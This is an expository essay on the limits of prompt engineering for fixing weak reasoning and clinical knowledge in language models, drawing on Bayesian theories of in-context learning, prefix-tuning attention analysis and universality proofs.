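# Limits of Prompting for Repairing Weak Reasoning and Clinical Knowledge in Language Models

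## What a prompt changes and what the argument claims

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. A user who asks it about a patient can influence the answer by rewording the question, adding instructions or pasting in other material. A prompt is the text a user places before or around a question to guide the answer, and prompt engineering is the work of improving that text. Prompt engineering requires no programming and no access to the inside of the model, which explains much of its appeal to doctors and medical researchers.

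Language models make errors in reasoning and in medicine, and researchers disagree about how much prompting can do to correct them. Many researchers, especially clinical ones, conclude that prompting can bring out abilities a model already has but cannot supply reasoning or medical knowledge that it lacks. They add that good prompts take a long time to find and give uneven gains.

### How a model produces text

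The pieces of text are tokens: words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually a likely one, and adds it to the text so far, and the model then computes the next set of probabilities. The result depends on the weights and the context. The weights are numbers, billions of them in a large model, that training adjusts and that afterwards stay fixed. The context is everything the model reads when it produces its next token, including the prompt, the query, any documents and its own output so far. In symbols, the model computes

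P(next token | context, weights).

A prompt changes a model's context but not its weights. It can still change the answer a great deal, because the new context shifts the probabilities at every later step, and each generated token becomes context for the next.

Changing the weights takes further training, or fine-tuning. Developers can fine-tune a model on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) or on pairs of preferred and rejected answers (direct preference optimisation). In *Medical Reasoning in the Era of LLMs*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) sort methods for improving medical reasoning by whether they change the weights, which separates fine-tuning from prompting and retrieval. Retrieval means finding relevant documents and placing them in the context, so it adds information that may not have been in the model's training data.

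Prompting became a general method with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights that OpenAI presented in 2020. Until then, developers had usually fine-tuned a model for each task on thousands of examples. OpenAI's researchers instead described the task in the input text, often with a few worked examples, without updating the weights. Its predecessor, GPT-2, had already shown the potential of this approach, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021).

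### Four things prompt text can carry

A user might ask a language model, "A 45-year-old woman has a severe headache that peaked within a minute. Does she need urgent investigation?" The user could add any of the following around that question.

| Prompt | Text added to the query | What it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | "Answer yes or no and give one reason." | An instruction |
| Persona prompt | "You are an expert neurologist." | An instruction, in the form of a role |
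| Few-shot prompt | "Dull headache after a day at a screen: no. New headache at 70 with jaw pain on chewing: yes." | Worked examples |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | "Work through the possible causes step by step before you answer." | Room for intermediate steps |
| Prompt with a guideline pasted in | "A headache that reaches full intensity within a minute can signal bleeding around the brain and needs urgent investigation." | Facts |

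All five are hard prompts, made of ordinary tokens that a person could type. Researchers can also give a model a soft prompt, a sequence of optimised vectors used in place of words. Prefix-tuning supplies such vectors at every layer of the network.

The instruction and the persona contain no medical knowledge. If training never linked sudden headaches to bleeding around the brain, telling the model it is an "expert neurologist" does not supply the link. In *Comparative performance of GPT-4, GPT-o3, GPT-5...*, a comparison of five models on ophthalmology questions, adding a role and some background to a direct question made no material difference to any model's accuracy. Prompting sometimes helps, though. A systematic review from the Mayo Clinic, *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models* (Patel, Khand and colleagues, 2026), cites a study of antibiotic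 prophylaxis in dentistry in which a brief expert persona raised accuracy from 83.6% to 90.0% across seven models.

Worked examples show the model which task to perform and what an answer looks like. They may also add a little knowledge, as the line about jaw pain does in the table, but often they do not. *Prompt Engineering in Clinical Practice*, a tutorial for clinicians (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), gives a few-shot prompt with cases of pneumonia, meningitis and tuberculosis, followed by a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and protein in her urine. The three examples contain nothing relevant to the expected answer, pre-eclampsia, so that diagnosis has to come from the model's weights.

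A chain-of-thought prompt adds computation but no outside information. The model writes intermediate steps into its context, so its final answer can use results it would otherwise have had to reach without writing anything down. *Demystifying Large Language Models for Medicine* (Jin, Wan and colleagues, 2024) recommends this kind of prompt to clinicians as the default, partly because written steps make an answer easier to check. Reasoning models write such steps without being told to, because developers train them, usually by reinforcement learning, to work through long intermediate steps.

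*The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) distinguishes two sources of facts. In knowledge generation, the user expects the model to supply the answer. In knowledge injection, the user or a connected source provides the knowledge and the model processes it. *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis* tested both approaches. One prompt contained a single direct question about a warning sign and relied on the model's own medical knowledge. The other added criteria from clinical practice guidelines, with definitions, key symptoms and explicit rules for when to count the sign as present.

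The argument against prompting is therefore strongest for bare instructions and weakest for prompts that supply facts. In one study that Patel and colleagues review, giving ChatGPT-4o a cardiology guideline to consult raised its accuracy on guideline questions from 71.1% to 92.1% without changing its weights. The model still has to find the relevant passage in its context and apply it, and that ability has to come from training.

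### Deficits and failures of elicitation

Suppose the model wrongly answers "no" to the headache query. Its weights may contain no connection between such a headache and bleeding. This would be a baseline deficit, meaning that the model lacks the ability or knowledge however the question is worded. Or the weights may contain the connection, but the wording failed to bring it out. This would be a failure of elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability it already has. The user sees the same wrong answer in both cases.

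*How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, 2019) used fill-in-the-blank questions to show that a model's answer can depend on how the prompt is worded. A model that misses the blank in "Obama is a _ by profession" may fill it correctly in "Obama worked as a _". Jiang collected and combined better wordings, which raised accuracy on a standard test of factual relations from 31.1% to 39.6%. Any single prompt therefore gives only a lower bound on what a model has stored.

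A formal version appears in *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024). Let q be one wording of a question about some fact, a the correct answer, and ε a threshold above one half. The fact counts as

- prompt-agnostic knowledge if P(a | q, weights) > ε for every wording q;
- unanswerable if P(a | q, weights) < ε for every wording q;
- prompt-sensitive knowledge in all other cases.

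A baseline deficit in knowledge corresponds to the unanswerable facts, those that no wording reliably elicits. A single wording that reliably works therefore rules out a deficit. One failed wording shows only that the fact is not prompt-agnostic, and repeated failure makes a deficit more likely but cannot prove it, because nobody can try every wording. The definition must also limit what counts as a wording, because a question that included the guideline would make almost any fact answerable.

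Repeated failures to answer a question do not prove that a model lacks the answer either. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports cases in which a model ranked the correct answer above every incorrect candidate yet failed to generate it in 1,000 attempts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates facts that a model has not encoded from facts that it has encoded but cannot recall directly. When reasoning models worked through intermediate steps before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that they had otherwise missed, but only 5–20% of the facts they had not encoded. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tested a smaller cue, the first token of the correct answer. It corrected about 60% of the failures that intermediate steps could also correct, and 27–34% of the rest. A first token gives away part of the answer, so some of these corrections may be good guesses. Even so, the two methods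 tend to recover the same facts, as one would expect if those facts were already in the weights.

Failures of reasoning are just as ambiguous. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) tested a model on one puzzle, which asks whether a car's owner should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The model never got it right with the bare question, or with only a role added. Adding the facts that the car was in the driveway and its owner was at home raised the pass rate to 30%. Without those facts, a role plus an instruction to set out the situation, task, action and result in order raised it to 85%. Anyone who had tried only the bare question would have wrongly concluded that the model could not solve the puzzle. A score of zero may therefore mean that the prompt failed to elicit an ability the model has, though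 one puzzle cannot show how common such cases are.

The remedy for a model's weak answers depends on whether it lacks knowledge or reasoning. Pasting a guideline into the prompt may fill a gap in knowledge but do little for a model that cannot apply the guideline. *Disentangling Reasoning and Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) split medical questions into those that mainly need knowledge and those that mainly need reasoning, and found that general-purpose models did consistently better on the knowledge questions, a difference that a single examination score hides.

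### The argument, premise by premise

The case against relying on prompts runs as follows.

1. A model's skills and knowledge reside in its weights.
2. A prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so it can only select among the skills and knowledge already there.
3. Many failures of reasoning and clinical knowledge are baseline deficits.
4. Finding a good prompt takes trial and error, and the gains do not carry across tasks.
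5. So repairing the deficits takes new weights or new information.

Writers seldom state all five together. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* states the first two almost in full, noting that prompting leaves the original model unchanged and assumes the model learned the necessary domain knowledge in training. Clinical papers often state the conclusion. *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine* says that prompt engineering "is not sufficient for all tasks", and that fine-tuning is the more robust approach when prompting is insufficient.

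The claim that a prompt can only select is literally false when the prompt contains a guideline, which can add information. The conclusion allows for this by including new information as a remedy, so the argument applies mainly to instructions, personas, most worked examples and intermediate steps. "Select" is a rather poor description of intermediate steps, since a model can combine several stored skills to produce a result that none of them gives alone.

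The effort of finding prompts by trial and error would be a reason for caution even if every failure were a failure of elicitation, where the model has the ability but the prompt doesn't bring it out. Prompts that were easy to find and reuse would still not help a model that lacks the ability. The conclusion therefore depends on the claim that many failures are such deficits. This is the hardest premise to establish because it requires showing that no reasonable prompt would have worked.

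### Clinical researchers for and against

Vilakati (2025), in *Prompt engineering for accurate statistical reasoning with large language models*, a study of medical statistics, warns that prompts that work in one context may fail in another, especially across models or subject areas. Small changes in phrasing or format can also alter the output, a weakness known as prompt sensitivity. Vilakati adds that designing a good prompt takes repeated tuning and expert knowledge, and that even then the user cannot inspect the model's internal reasoning to find out why an answer went wrong. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* similarly describes the best prompting strategies as "largely empirical", and *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) reports that a good prompt for GPT-4o was not necessarily a good one for GPT-5.

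Vilakati's own experiment nevertheless favoured prompting. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared blood pressure in two groups of patients with unequal variances, which made the ordinary t-test the wrong choice. When the prompt only asked for a t-test, neither model checked the assumptions, and they scored 2.4 and 2.6 out of 4. Both scored 4 when given step-by-step instructions to test for normality and equal variances first. On a second dataset, GPT-4.1 scored 1.2 with the basic prompt, while Claude already scored 4. The models could evidently run the checks but had not done so unasked, which is a failure of elicitation. But the better prompts named the checks, so part of the statistical judgement came from the person who wrote them. The experiment used only two small artificial datasets, so it is unclear how far this result extends.

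Patel and colleagues come closest to stating the whole argument for medicine. They reviewed 35 studies and found that small changes to a prompt routinely shifted accuracy by 5 to 15 percentage points. They also found "a clear ceiling", because new prompts could not make up for missing clinical knowledge or inadequate retrieved documents. They cite only two of the 35 studies for that ceiling, and they judged 25 of the 35 to be at high risk of bias. *Ethical implications of using general-purpose LLMs in clinical settings* reports more pessimistic results. Its best strategy improved on a bare prompt by 13.0% but still reached only 66.5% of the maximum score, and nearly 9% of the optimised responses raised critical safety concerns. A shortfall that persists under every prompt in a study is consistent with a deficit in knowledge or reasoning, although an untested prompt might have done better.

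By contrast, *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic tool* credits detailed prompts for the high accuracy of three models on clinical scenarios and calls for more teaching of prompt engineering. Liu and colleagues wrote their tutorial to teach it. They describe seven techniques, with a sample clinical prompt for each, and advise clinicians to revise a prompt until the answer is complete and consistent with guidelines. They concede that the techniques give inconsistent results across clinical applications, may not overcome a model's weakness on rare diseases, and depend on the underlying model.

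Liu and colleagues' examples show how easily the different contents of a prompt can be confused. They turn "What are the treatment options for diabetes?" into a question about a 65-year-old with type 2 diabetes and stage 3 kidney disease who cannot tolerate metformin, and ask for an answer according to the 2023 guidelines of the American Diabetes Association. The details about the patient are facts, and no model could have answered well without them. But the prompt only names the guideline and does not include its contents. If the model did not learn those contents in training and cannot look them up, the request is a bare instruction, and the answer may sound like the guideline without following it. The tutorial's "generated knowledge" technique has the same limit. The model first writes a summary of the relevant medicine and then answers from that summary, so any error in the weights can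 affect both. Liu and colleagues tell clinicians to check the output against the primary literature and medical databases, and the missing information would have to come from those sources.

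## Prompting as selection among skills already learned

The second premise of the argument is that a prompt can only select among the skills and knowledge already in the weights. Two theories support this premise best. The first treats the trained model as a forecaster that uses the prompt to infer which of its training tasks the prompt belongs to. The second describes what effects extra text can have on the network's internal calculations.

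### A prompt as evidence about the task

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treat a trained model as a Bayesian predictor. The predictor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible task, and revises those probabilities into a posterior as evidence comes in. A task is any source of sequences with its own regularities, such as French translations, cardiology exam questions or flips of a particular coin.

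The way a network learns explains why it might end up behaving like this. Suppose that training repeatedly picks a task at random, generates a sequence from it and adjusts the weights to predict each token a little better. Nothing in the sequence names the task. The forecasts with the least error on average then weigh every task by how probable it is, given the text so far:

P(next token | context) = Σ P(next token | context, task) × P(task | context),

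where the sum runs over the training tasks and

P(task | context) ∝ P(context | task) × P(task).

A large enough network approaches these forecasts if it is trained for long enough. After training, it adapts to a new sequence without changing its weights. Genewein and colleagues argue that training on ordinary text has a similar effect because the text comes from a huge variety of sources, even though developers do not train language models on labelled tasks in this way.

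On this account, a prompt is evidence that raises the probability of the tasks that could plausibly have produced its text and lowers the probability of the rest. The second premise then holds mathematically, because a task's prior probability is a factor in its posterior probability, so a task with a prior of zero has a posterior of zero whatever the prompt.

A prompt is optimal if it makes the model predict the target task as well as a predictor built for that task alone. Genewein and colleagues show that such a prompt exists if the target is a single task with a non-zero prior probability. A long enough sequence of ordinary tokens will then concentrate almost all of the posterior on that task. Optimal prompting may be impossible if the target is a mixture of several tasks, even when the model has learned every one of them, or if the target requires behaviour unlike that of any training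 task.

Worked examples can supply the evidence quickly. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, prove that for a task covered in training, the prediction error after N examples is eventually at most

β·e^(−αN) + ε.

The rate α depends on how well the examples separate the target from its closest rival, and ε measures how far the real model departs from the ideal Bayesian one. Repeating the same instruction beside every example adds nothing, because the copies contain no new information. An instruction can also mislead the model. For example, "please revert" means "please reply" in Indian English, but a model that has read a lot of computer code may associate "revert" with undoing a change. Enough examples can outweigh a misleading instruction, because the instruction counts only once while each new example adds evidence. This result requires extra assumptions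 about how the model handles wording it never saw paired with the task.

### One coin, then two

Genewein and colleagues tested their conditions on coin flips, for which the ideal forecast has an exact formula. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and an LSTM, an older type that reads a sequence one token at a time. Each training sequence contained 100 flips of one coin, and every chance of heads between 0 and 1 was equally likely. After h heads in n flips, the ideal forecast for another head is

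(h + 1) / (n + 2).

The forecast starts at one half and moves towards the observed share of heads.

One target that meets both conditions is a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time. A prompt of 20 heads and 80 tails moves the forecast to 21/102, or 0.206, and one more head moves it only to 0.214. A prompt of three tails gives a forecast of exactly 0.2, but a single head then raises it to 0.33. A good prompt therefore has to bring the forecast close to the target and supply enough evidence that further flips change it little.

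None of the 64 possible hard prompts of six flips made the networks optimal on the 0.2 coin. Six flips can set the first forecast to 0.125 or 0.25, but not to any value in between. A soft prompt of six optimised vectors did make both networks optimal. These vectors do not correspond to heads or tails, so they can set the network's internal state in ways that six real flips cannot. A model may therefore have a skill that a short prompt in ordinary tokens does not fully bring out.

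In similar experiments with binary sequences, Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) found in *Why Is Prompting Hard?* that samples of the target task can be surprisingly poor prompts. The best prompts often looked odd and made sense only given the training distribution, which users of a large model rarely know.

The next target is an even mixture of two coins, which land heads with probability 0.2 and 0.8. One is picked at random and used for every flip. The networks' training included coins like both. The correct forecast for heads starts at 0.5. After one head, the 0.8 coin is four times as probable as the 0.2 coin, so the forecast rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The table below compares the correct forecasts with those of the ideal predictor for coins of every bias, first without a prompt and then after a prompt of four heads and four tails.

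| Flips after the prompt | Right forecast for the mixture | No prompt | Balanced prompt of eight flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One head | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Eight heads, two tails | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Ten heads | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

Without a prompt, the predictor is almost right after one head. After ten heads in a row, it overestimates the chance of another, because its training included coins that land heads 95% of the time and the mixture has none. The balanced prompt prevents this overestimate but makes the predictor react too slowly.

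No other prompt does better throughout. The first forecast is 0.5 only if the prompt contains equal numbers of heads and tails. With k of each, the forecast after one head is (k + 2)/(2k + 3), which is at most two thirds and so never reaches 0.68. This is because the mixture needs a posterior with two peaks, at 0.2 and 0.8. When every bias is equally likely at the start, the posterior over biases has a single peak after any sequence of flips, and that peak narrows as flips accumulate.

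The trained networks behaved as the theory predicts. Genewein and colleagues measured prediction error on 2,048 sequences of 200 flips from the mixture. Soft prompts of six vectors reduced the error but did not reach the optimum, and neither did prompts of 25 vectors. Full fine-tuning reached it, as did low-rank adaptation (LoRA) on the transformer, a kind of fine-tuning that uses less compute by freezing the original weights and training small matrices added to them. Changing the weights makes the network worse at predicting the coins it originally learned, though a developer who keeps a copy of the old weights can restore its earlier performance.

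### Where the Bayesian account gives way

The result for the two coins depends on the prior. Genewein and colleagues point out that if a predictor had learned only two coins, a balanced prompt would leave both possibilities open. An unusual prompt can also make more possibilities plausible. Suppose a predictor starts with a 99% probability that a coin is fair and a 1% probability that it always lands tails. After seven tails in a row, the probability that it always lands tails rises to about 56%.

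They also construct a predictor that reads its prompt as a program specifying which mixture to predict, so one short prompt can produce any mixture the user wants. They call this construction artificial, and for coin flips it is. But a language model can read sentences, and "the coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time" is rather like such a program. The impossibility result therefore applies most securely to prompts made of examples and least securely to prompts that describe the task. Other theorists have proved that prompts can make specially built transformers compute anything computable. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), however, proves limits on hard prompts of practical length.

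Results from untrained networks fit the idea of selection less well. Genewein and colleagues gave soft prompts to a transformer with random weights, which had learned no skills. The prompts brought it close to the ideal forecasts for coins of every bias and fairly close for the two-coin mixture. Performance fell quickly beyond 50 flips, the length used to optimise the prompts, and the same method did almost nothing for an untrained LSTM. Soft prompts can apparently produce some behaviour that a network never learned in training, but the experiment does not show that a prompt in words could do so.

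*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) tested how several open language models predict coin flips, including Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and Mistral with 7 billion. All of them started out biased towards heads. Telling them the coin's bias had little effect on the models without instruction training, which still gave heads a probability of roughly 60–80%. Instruction-trained models did somewhat better, mainly for coins that always landed the same way. Showing the models sample flips worked better than stating the bias. Three flips improved the forecasts markedly, though even 100 did not make them fully match the coin's bias.

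The researchers then switched the coin's chance of heads from 75% to 25% halfway through a sequence. The models updated their forecasts in a broadly Bayesian way, except that they gave older flips less weight than recent ones. Gupta and colleagues concluded that the error came mostly from poor priors rather than poor updating.

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) later reported less favourable results. It gave seven open models of 3 to 70 billion weights up to 100 flips, one at a time, and compared their forecasts with the same (h + 1)/(n + 2) formula. The forecasts usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Small models stayed too close to one half, and larger ones often became overconfident. In a separate test with simulated patients, the larger models were better at recognising whether a patient tended to exaggerate or play down symptoms, but this did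 not reliably improve their judgements of urgency, which drifted towards the extremes. Recognising what kind of task one faces is evidently a different ability from performing it well, and the Bayesian account mostly concerns recognition.

These models are small and old by late-2026 standards. The results support the general idea that examples act as evidence about the task, but they don't show that a real language model is an exact Bayesian predictor. The proof about two coins is therefore a guide to what may go wrong with a prompt, and it does not establish whether a given clinical prompt will fail.

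### What a prefix does to attention

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, reach a similar conclusion from the inside of the network. A transformer represents each token as a vector and processes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step lets every position collect information from other positions, and a feed-forward step then transforms the result at each position separately. The attention weights decide how much each position contributes. (They are computed afresh for every input, unlike the trained weights of the network.)

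For a given position i, the layer first computes a score s(i, j) for every position j that it can read. It turns the scores into attention weights that add up to one:

A(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σ exp(s(i, r)), summing over all positions r.

Adding a prefix vector at position 0 leaves the scores between content tokens as they were. It only adds exp(s(i, 0)) to the denominator. If a is the share of attention that the prefix takes, the attention on each content token becomes

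A′(i, j) = A(i, j) × (1 − a).

Suppose a model is processing the headache question from the previous section, and at some position its attention weights are 0.6 on "headache", 0.3 on "severe" and 0.1 on "minute". A prefix that takes half of the attention changes them to 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, but their ratio is still 6 to 3 to 1. A clinician would want the model to give more weight to "minute", since the speed of onset is the warning sign, but no prefix can make that word outweigh "headache" in this layer.

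The effect on the layer's output follows directly. If t is the output without the prefix and v is the vector that the prefix contributes, the new output is

t′ = (1 − a) × t + a × v.

The prefix pulls the output towards a fixed vector v, and the content affects only how strong the pull is. A longer prefix contributes several such vectors, so it can pull in more directions, but Petrov and colleagues found that trained prefixes made little use of this. Fine-tuning can change the scores themselves, and therefore the ratios.

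The same limit applies to hard prompts, which are written in words. Any hard prompt placed before the query corresponds to a soft prompt made of those words' vectors, and any soft prompt corresponds to a prefix. A hard prompt in that position can therefore do only what some prefix can do.

### Sorting and counting

Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on very small transformers. They trained a network with one layer and one attention head (one set of attention weights) to sort ten digits in ascending order, and it got 91% of sequences exactly right. When they tried to adapt it to descending order, full fine-tuning reached 85%, while a trained prefix of one vector scored 0%.

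The attention weights explain the failure. The network had learned to attend first to the smallest digits, but descending order requires attending first to the largest. The prefix could not reverse this pattern. Full fine-tuning did, but it also reduced accuracy on ascending order to 0%. Because the network had only one layer, it met the exact conditions of the derivation, so the failure was to be expected and is weak evidence about deeper models.

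A prefix worked well when the network already had the skill. The researchers trained another one-layer network on four tasks in equal proportions: sorting upwards, sorting downwards, adding one to every digit and adding two. Nothing in the input indicated which task to perform, so the network picked roughly at random and scored 22–25% on each. A prefix trained for one task raised the score on that task to 90–98%. With these prefixes, the internal states just before the first answer formed a separate cluster for each task, whereas without a prefix they showed no sign of which task the network would perform. Petrov and colleagues suggest that the attention layer prepares all four answers in parallel and that the pull towards v determines which one the feed-forward step uses.

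The most informative experiment used a 40-layer network. After training it on the same four tasks, the researchers trained prefixes of ten vectors for two new tasks, on which the network had scored 0%. The first task was to sort the digits in ascending order and add one to each, so that 3, 1, 2 becomes 2, 3, 4. The second, called the double histogram, was to replace each digit with the number of times it occurs, so that 3, 1, 3, 2 becomes 2, 1, 2, 1. With the prefixes, the network scored 93% on the first task and 1% on the second.

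| Task | Did the network practise it in training? | Accuracy with a prefix | Accuracy after changing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting downwards, one layer | No, only upwards | 0% | 85% (full fine-tuning) |
| Any one of four practised tasks, one layer | Yes | 90–98% | High, no figure given |
| Sorting upwards and adding one, 40 layers | Both parts, but never together | 93% | Not reported |
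| Double histogram | No | 1% (40 layers) | 92% (LoRA, 4 layers) |

A hand-built transformer needs only two layers to solve the double histogram, so the task is not hard. In a four-layer network, LoRA reached 92% on the task while a prefix with exactly as many trainable parameters stayed at 0%, so the prefix did not fail merely because it had few parameters. Counting repeated digits requires each position to find matching digits elsewhere, which the network had not learned to do from any of its four training tasks.

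Even in these small networks, a prefix could combine two skills into a procedure the network had never carried out, but it could not supply a skill the network lacked.

Petrov and colleagues also propose using this pattern to diagnose missing skills. If a trained prefix fails on a task, the model probably lacks one of the necessary skills. Nobody can try every wording of a question, but the best possible prefix does at least as well as any hard prompt of the same length in the same position. A failed prefix is therefore better evidence of a baseline deficit than a handful of failed wordings, though it is not proof, because the training may have missed the best prefix. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial systems do not have.

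### From one layer to many

The attention result is exact for a single layer. Petrov and colleagues confirmed it in the first layer of LLaMA, an open language model from Meta, where a prefix left the relative attention on the content unchanged. Relative attention can change in later layers, because the first layer's output has already moved towards v and the second layer computes its scores from these different vectors.

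Petrov and colleagues calculated what a prefix adds to the second layer's attention scores in a simplified model with two attention layers. Each added term depends on the content of at most one position. Fine-tuning can also change the part of the score that depends on two positions jointly. Roughly, a prefix can make a word more prominent for later layers, but it cannot add a new rule about which words belong together. Petrov and colleagues did not prove a comparable limit for deep networks in general.

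In a full-sized model, a prefix can greatly change the attention pattern. In *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained prefixes for LLaMA2-7B-Chat and inspected the attention in its final layer. They removed the prefix's share and rescaled the rest. In a single layer this would have restored the original pattern exactly, but here the result was clearly different. They showed only one example from each of two datasets, but a few clear cases are enough to show that the one-layer limit does not apply to the full model.

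Prefix-tuning performed badly when Wang and colleagues compared several methods in six settings with very little training data. Their averages imply that LoRA beat it by about 21 percentage points. They attribute the poor performance to competition for attention between the prefix and the input. The model loses track of the particular question if the prefix takes a large share of attention, and the prefix has little influence if the input is long. So when a prefix fails in a large model, the cause may be the method rather than a skill the model lacks.

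The derivation does not cover all prompts in everyday use. It applies to text placed before the query, and Petrov and colleagues leave open whether instructions placed after the query can do more. It also compares attention over the same content with and without a prefix, whereas a prompt that leads the model to write out intermediate steps adds new content that later positions can read.

*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) is more tentative in its published version than in its 2023 version. The 2023 statement that prompts and prefixes "cannot learn novel tasks that require new attention patterns" became "may not be able to", and "strictly less expressive than full fine-tuning" became "potentially less expressive". Clinical writers who want to cite this work against prompting should use the later wording.

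### What counts as a new task

Both theories allow that prompting can fail on a task that is new to the model. In a toy experiment, researchers can tell whether a task is new because they know exactly what the network was trained on. Large language models are trained on a substantial part of the written record, and Genewein and colleagues concede that at this scale it is hard to say what is substantially new.

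A task's absence from the training data is not enough to show that a model can't do it when prompted. Genewein and colleagues note that a network trained on coins of random bias can handle a bias that was never in its training data. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) show how such generalisation can arise in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They trained small transformers on linear regression problems. Each task was a hidden rule that multiplied eight input numbers by eight fixed coefficients and added the results. The network was given up to 16 examples with noisy answers and had to predict the next answer.

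With up to about 64 training tasks, the networks behaved like a Bayesian predictor that assigns probability only to those tasks. They did well on rules from training but badly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, their behaviour increasingly differed from that predictor's. The researchers found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Above it, further training on the same tasks brought the networks closer to ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works for any set of coefficients. They could then solve problems with new rules, but made slightly larger errors on the rules from training.

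This is a counterexample to the simplest Bayesian account, in which every task absent from training has a prior of zero. A network can learn a general method from many particular cases and, when prompted, apply it to a new one. But Raventós and colleagues changed only the numbers, and the new cases were still linear rules with eight inputs. The double histogram therefore remains the better model of a task that requires a missing operation.

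Tong and colleagues study tasks with a prior of zero, which a prompt cannot select directly. A model may still complete such a task by carrying out a plan made of steps it already performs well. The error of the final result is bounded by the accumulated errors of the steps, so one weak step can spoil it. The analysis takes the plan as given and does not address how the model would find it.

A patient may have a combination of illnesses that no published case describes. A model may still have learned how to adjust a dose for poor kidney function, check for drug interactions and apply a guideline to each illness, and a prompt that sets out these steps in order may help a great deal. But if the model is unreliable at adjusting doses, it can follow the same prompt and still get the dose wrong.

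A task can be effectively new to a model even if it appears in the training data. Tong and colleagues remark that the data may pair an instruction with a task too rarely for the model to learn the pairing. The same is probably true of rare diseases, since a few case reports among billions of documents may not give the model any usable knowledge of a disease.

*CL-bench* (2026) tests novelty more directly. Its 1,899 tasks depend on knowledge that models are unlikely to have learned in training but that is provided in the context. As of February 2026, the best model, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of them. Newer models may do much better.

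## Proofs that prompts can do anything, and their conditions

Theorists have designed transformers that can carry out any computation, given the right prompt, so the premise that a prompt can only select among learned skills is false for some transformers. How much this weakens the case against prompting depends on how they chose the weights and what their prompts contain.

### A transformer that runs programs

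A function is computable if some mechanical step-by-step procedure gives the right output for every input. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Ask, and it shall be given* that a single transformer of fixed, finite size can compute every such function when given a finite prompt specific to that function. The same prompt works for inputs of any length. This property of prompting is called Turing-completeness, after the Turing machine, the simple theoretical computer that defines what is computable.

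In this construction, the prompt is a program and the transformer is the computer that runs it. The program works on two endless tapes whose cells each hold a 0 or a 1, and a pointer marks the current cell on each tape. An instruction can move a pointer one cell left or right, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction if the current cell holds a particular digit, or halt. Every program, input and execution step can be written with 23 different tokens.

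The transformer simulates the tapes by writing each step it executes into its context. From this record, it can recover the contents of the tapes and the next instruction. For example, the small program below changes a 0 to a 1 and leaves a 1 unchanged.

| Instruction in the prompt | What the model writes if the cell holds 0 | What the model writes if the cell holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0. If the cell holds 1, jump to instruction 2 | Condition not met | Condition met, go forward two |
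| 1. Write 1 | Write 1 | Nothing, because it skips this instruction |
| 2. Halt | Halt | Halt |

The written steps are essential. Qiu and colleagues cite an earlier proof that a transformer without them cannot even compute whether a string of digits contains an odd number of 1s.

If a two-tape Turing machine needs t(n) steps for an input of length n, the transformer needs a number of written steps proportional to t(n). For machines with more tapes, the number may grow slightly faster, but at most in proportion to t(n) × log t(n). The transformer's arithmetic also has to become slightly more precise as the computation gets longer, whereas real models calculate with a fixed number of digits.

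A finite prompt cannot list the answers when there are infinitely many inputs, and the weights cannot contain every function in advance, because there are infinitely many functions. The prompt therefore supplies a procedure that the weights did not contain. One could still say that the prompt selects a skill, namely running programs, but only in the sense that all software selects among a computer's skills. In that sense, the premise that prompts only select existing skills gives no reason to doubt that they can repair weak reasoning.

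### Prompts that store a function

Petrov set out to prove a fundamental limit on what prompting can do. That work showed that a prefix cannot change the relative attention among the words of a query. The search for a stronger limit failed and led to a proof of nearly the opposite, as Petrov (2025) recounts in *Universal In-context Approximation*.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) showed in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* that a single attention head with a suitable prefix can approximate any continuous function to any accuracy. The inputs are points on a sphere, usually a high-dimensional one. Each prefix vector stores a location on the sphere and the function's value there. An input attends most strongly to the locations closest to it, so the output is an average of the stored values, weighted toward those nearby.

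This is compatible with the earlier limit that a prefix cannot change how the words of a query attend to one another, because each input gets its answer by attending to the prefix. For functions of a whole sequence of T inputs, the researchers use a transformer with T + 2 attention layers.

The prefix may have to be extremely long. If the sphere has m dimensions and ε is the permitted error, the length that the proof guarantees to be sufficient grows in proportion to

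ε^−(10 + 14m + 4m²).

For m = 8, the smallest case covered, halving the error multiplies this length by 2^378, a number with 114 digits. Petrov notes that a better proof might give a much lower figure.

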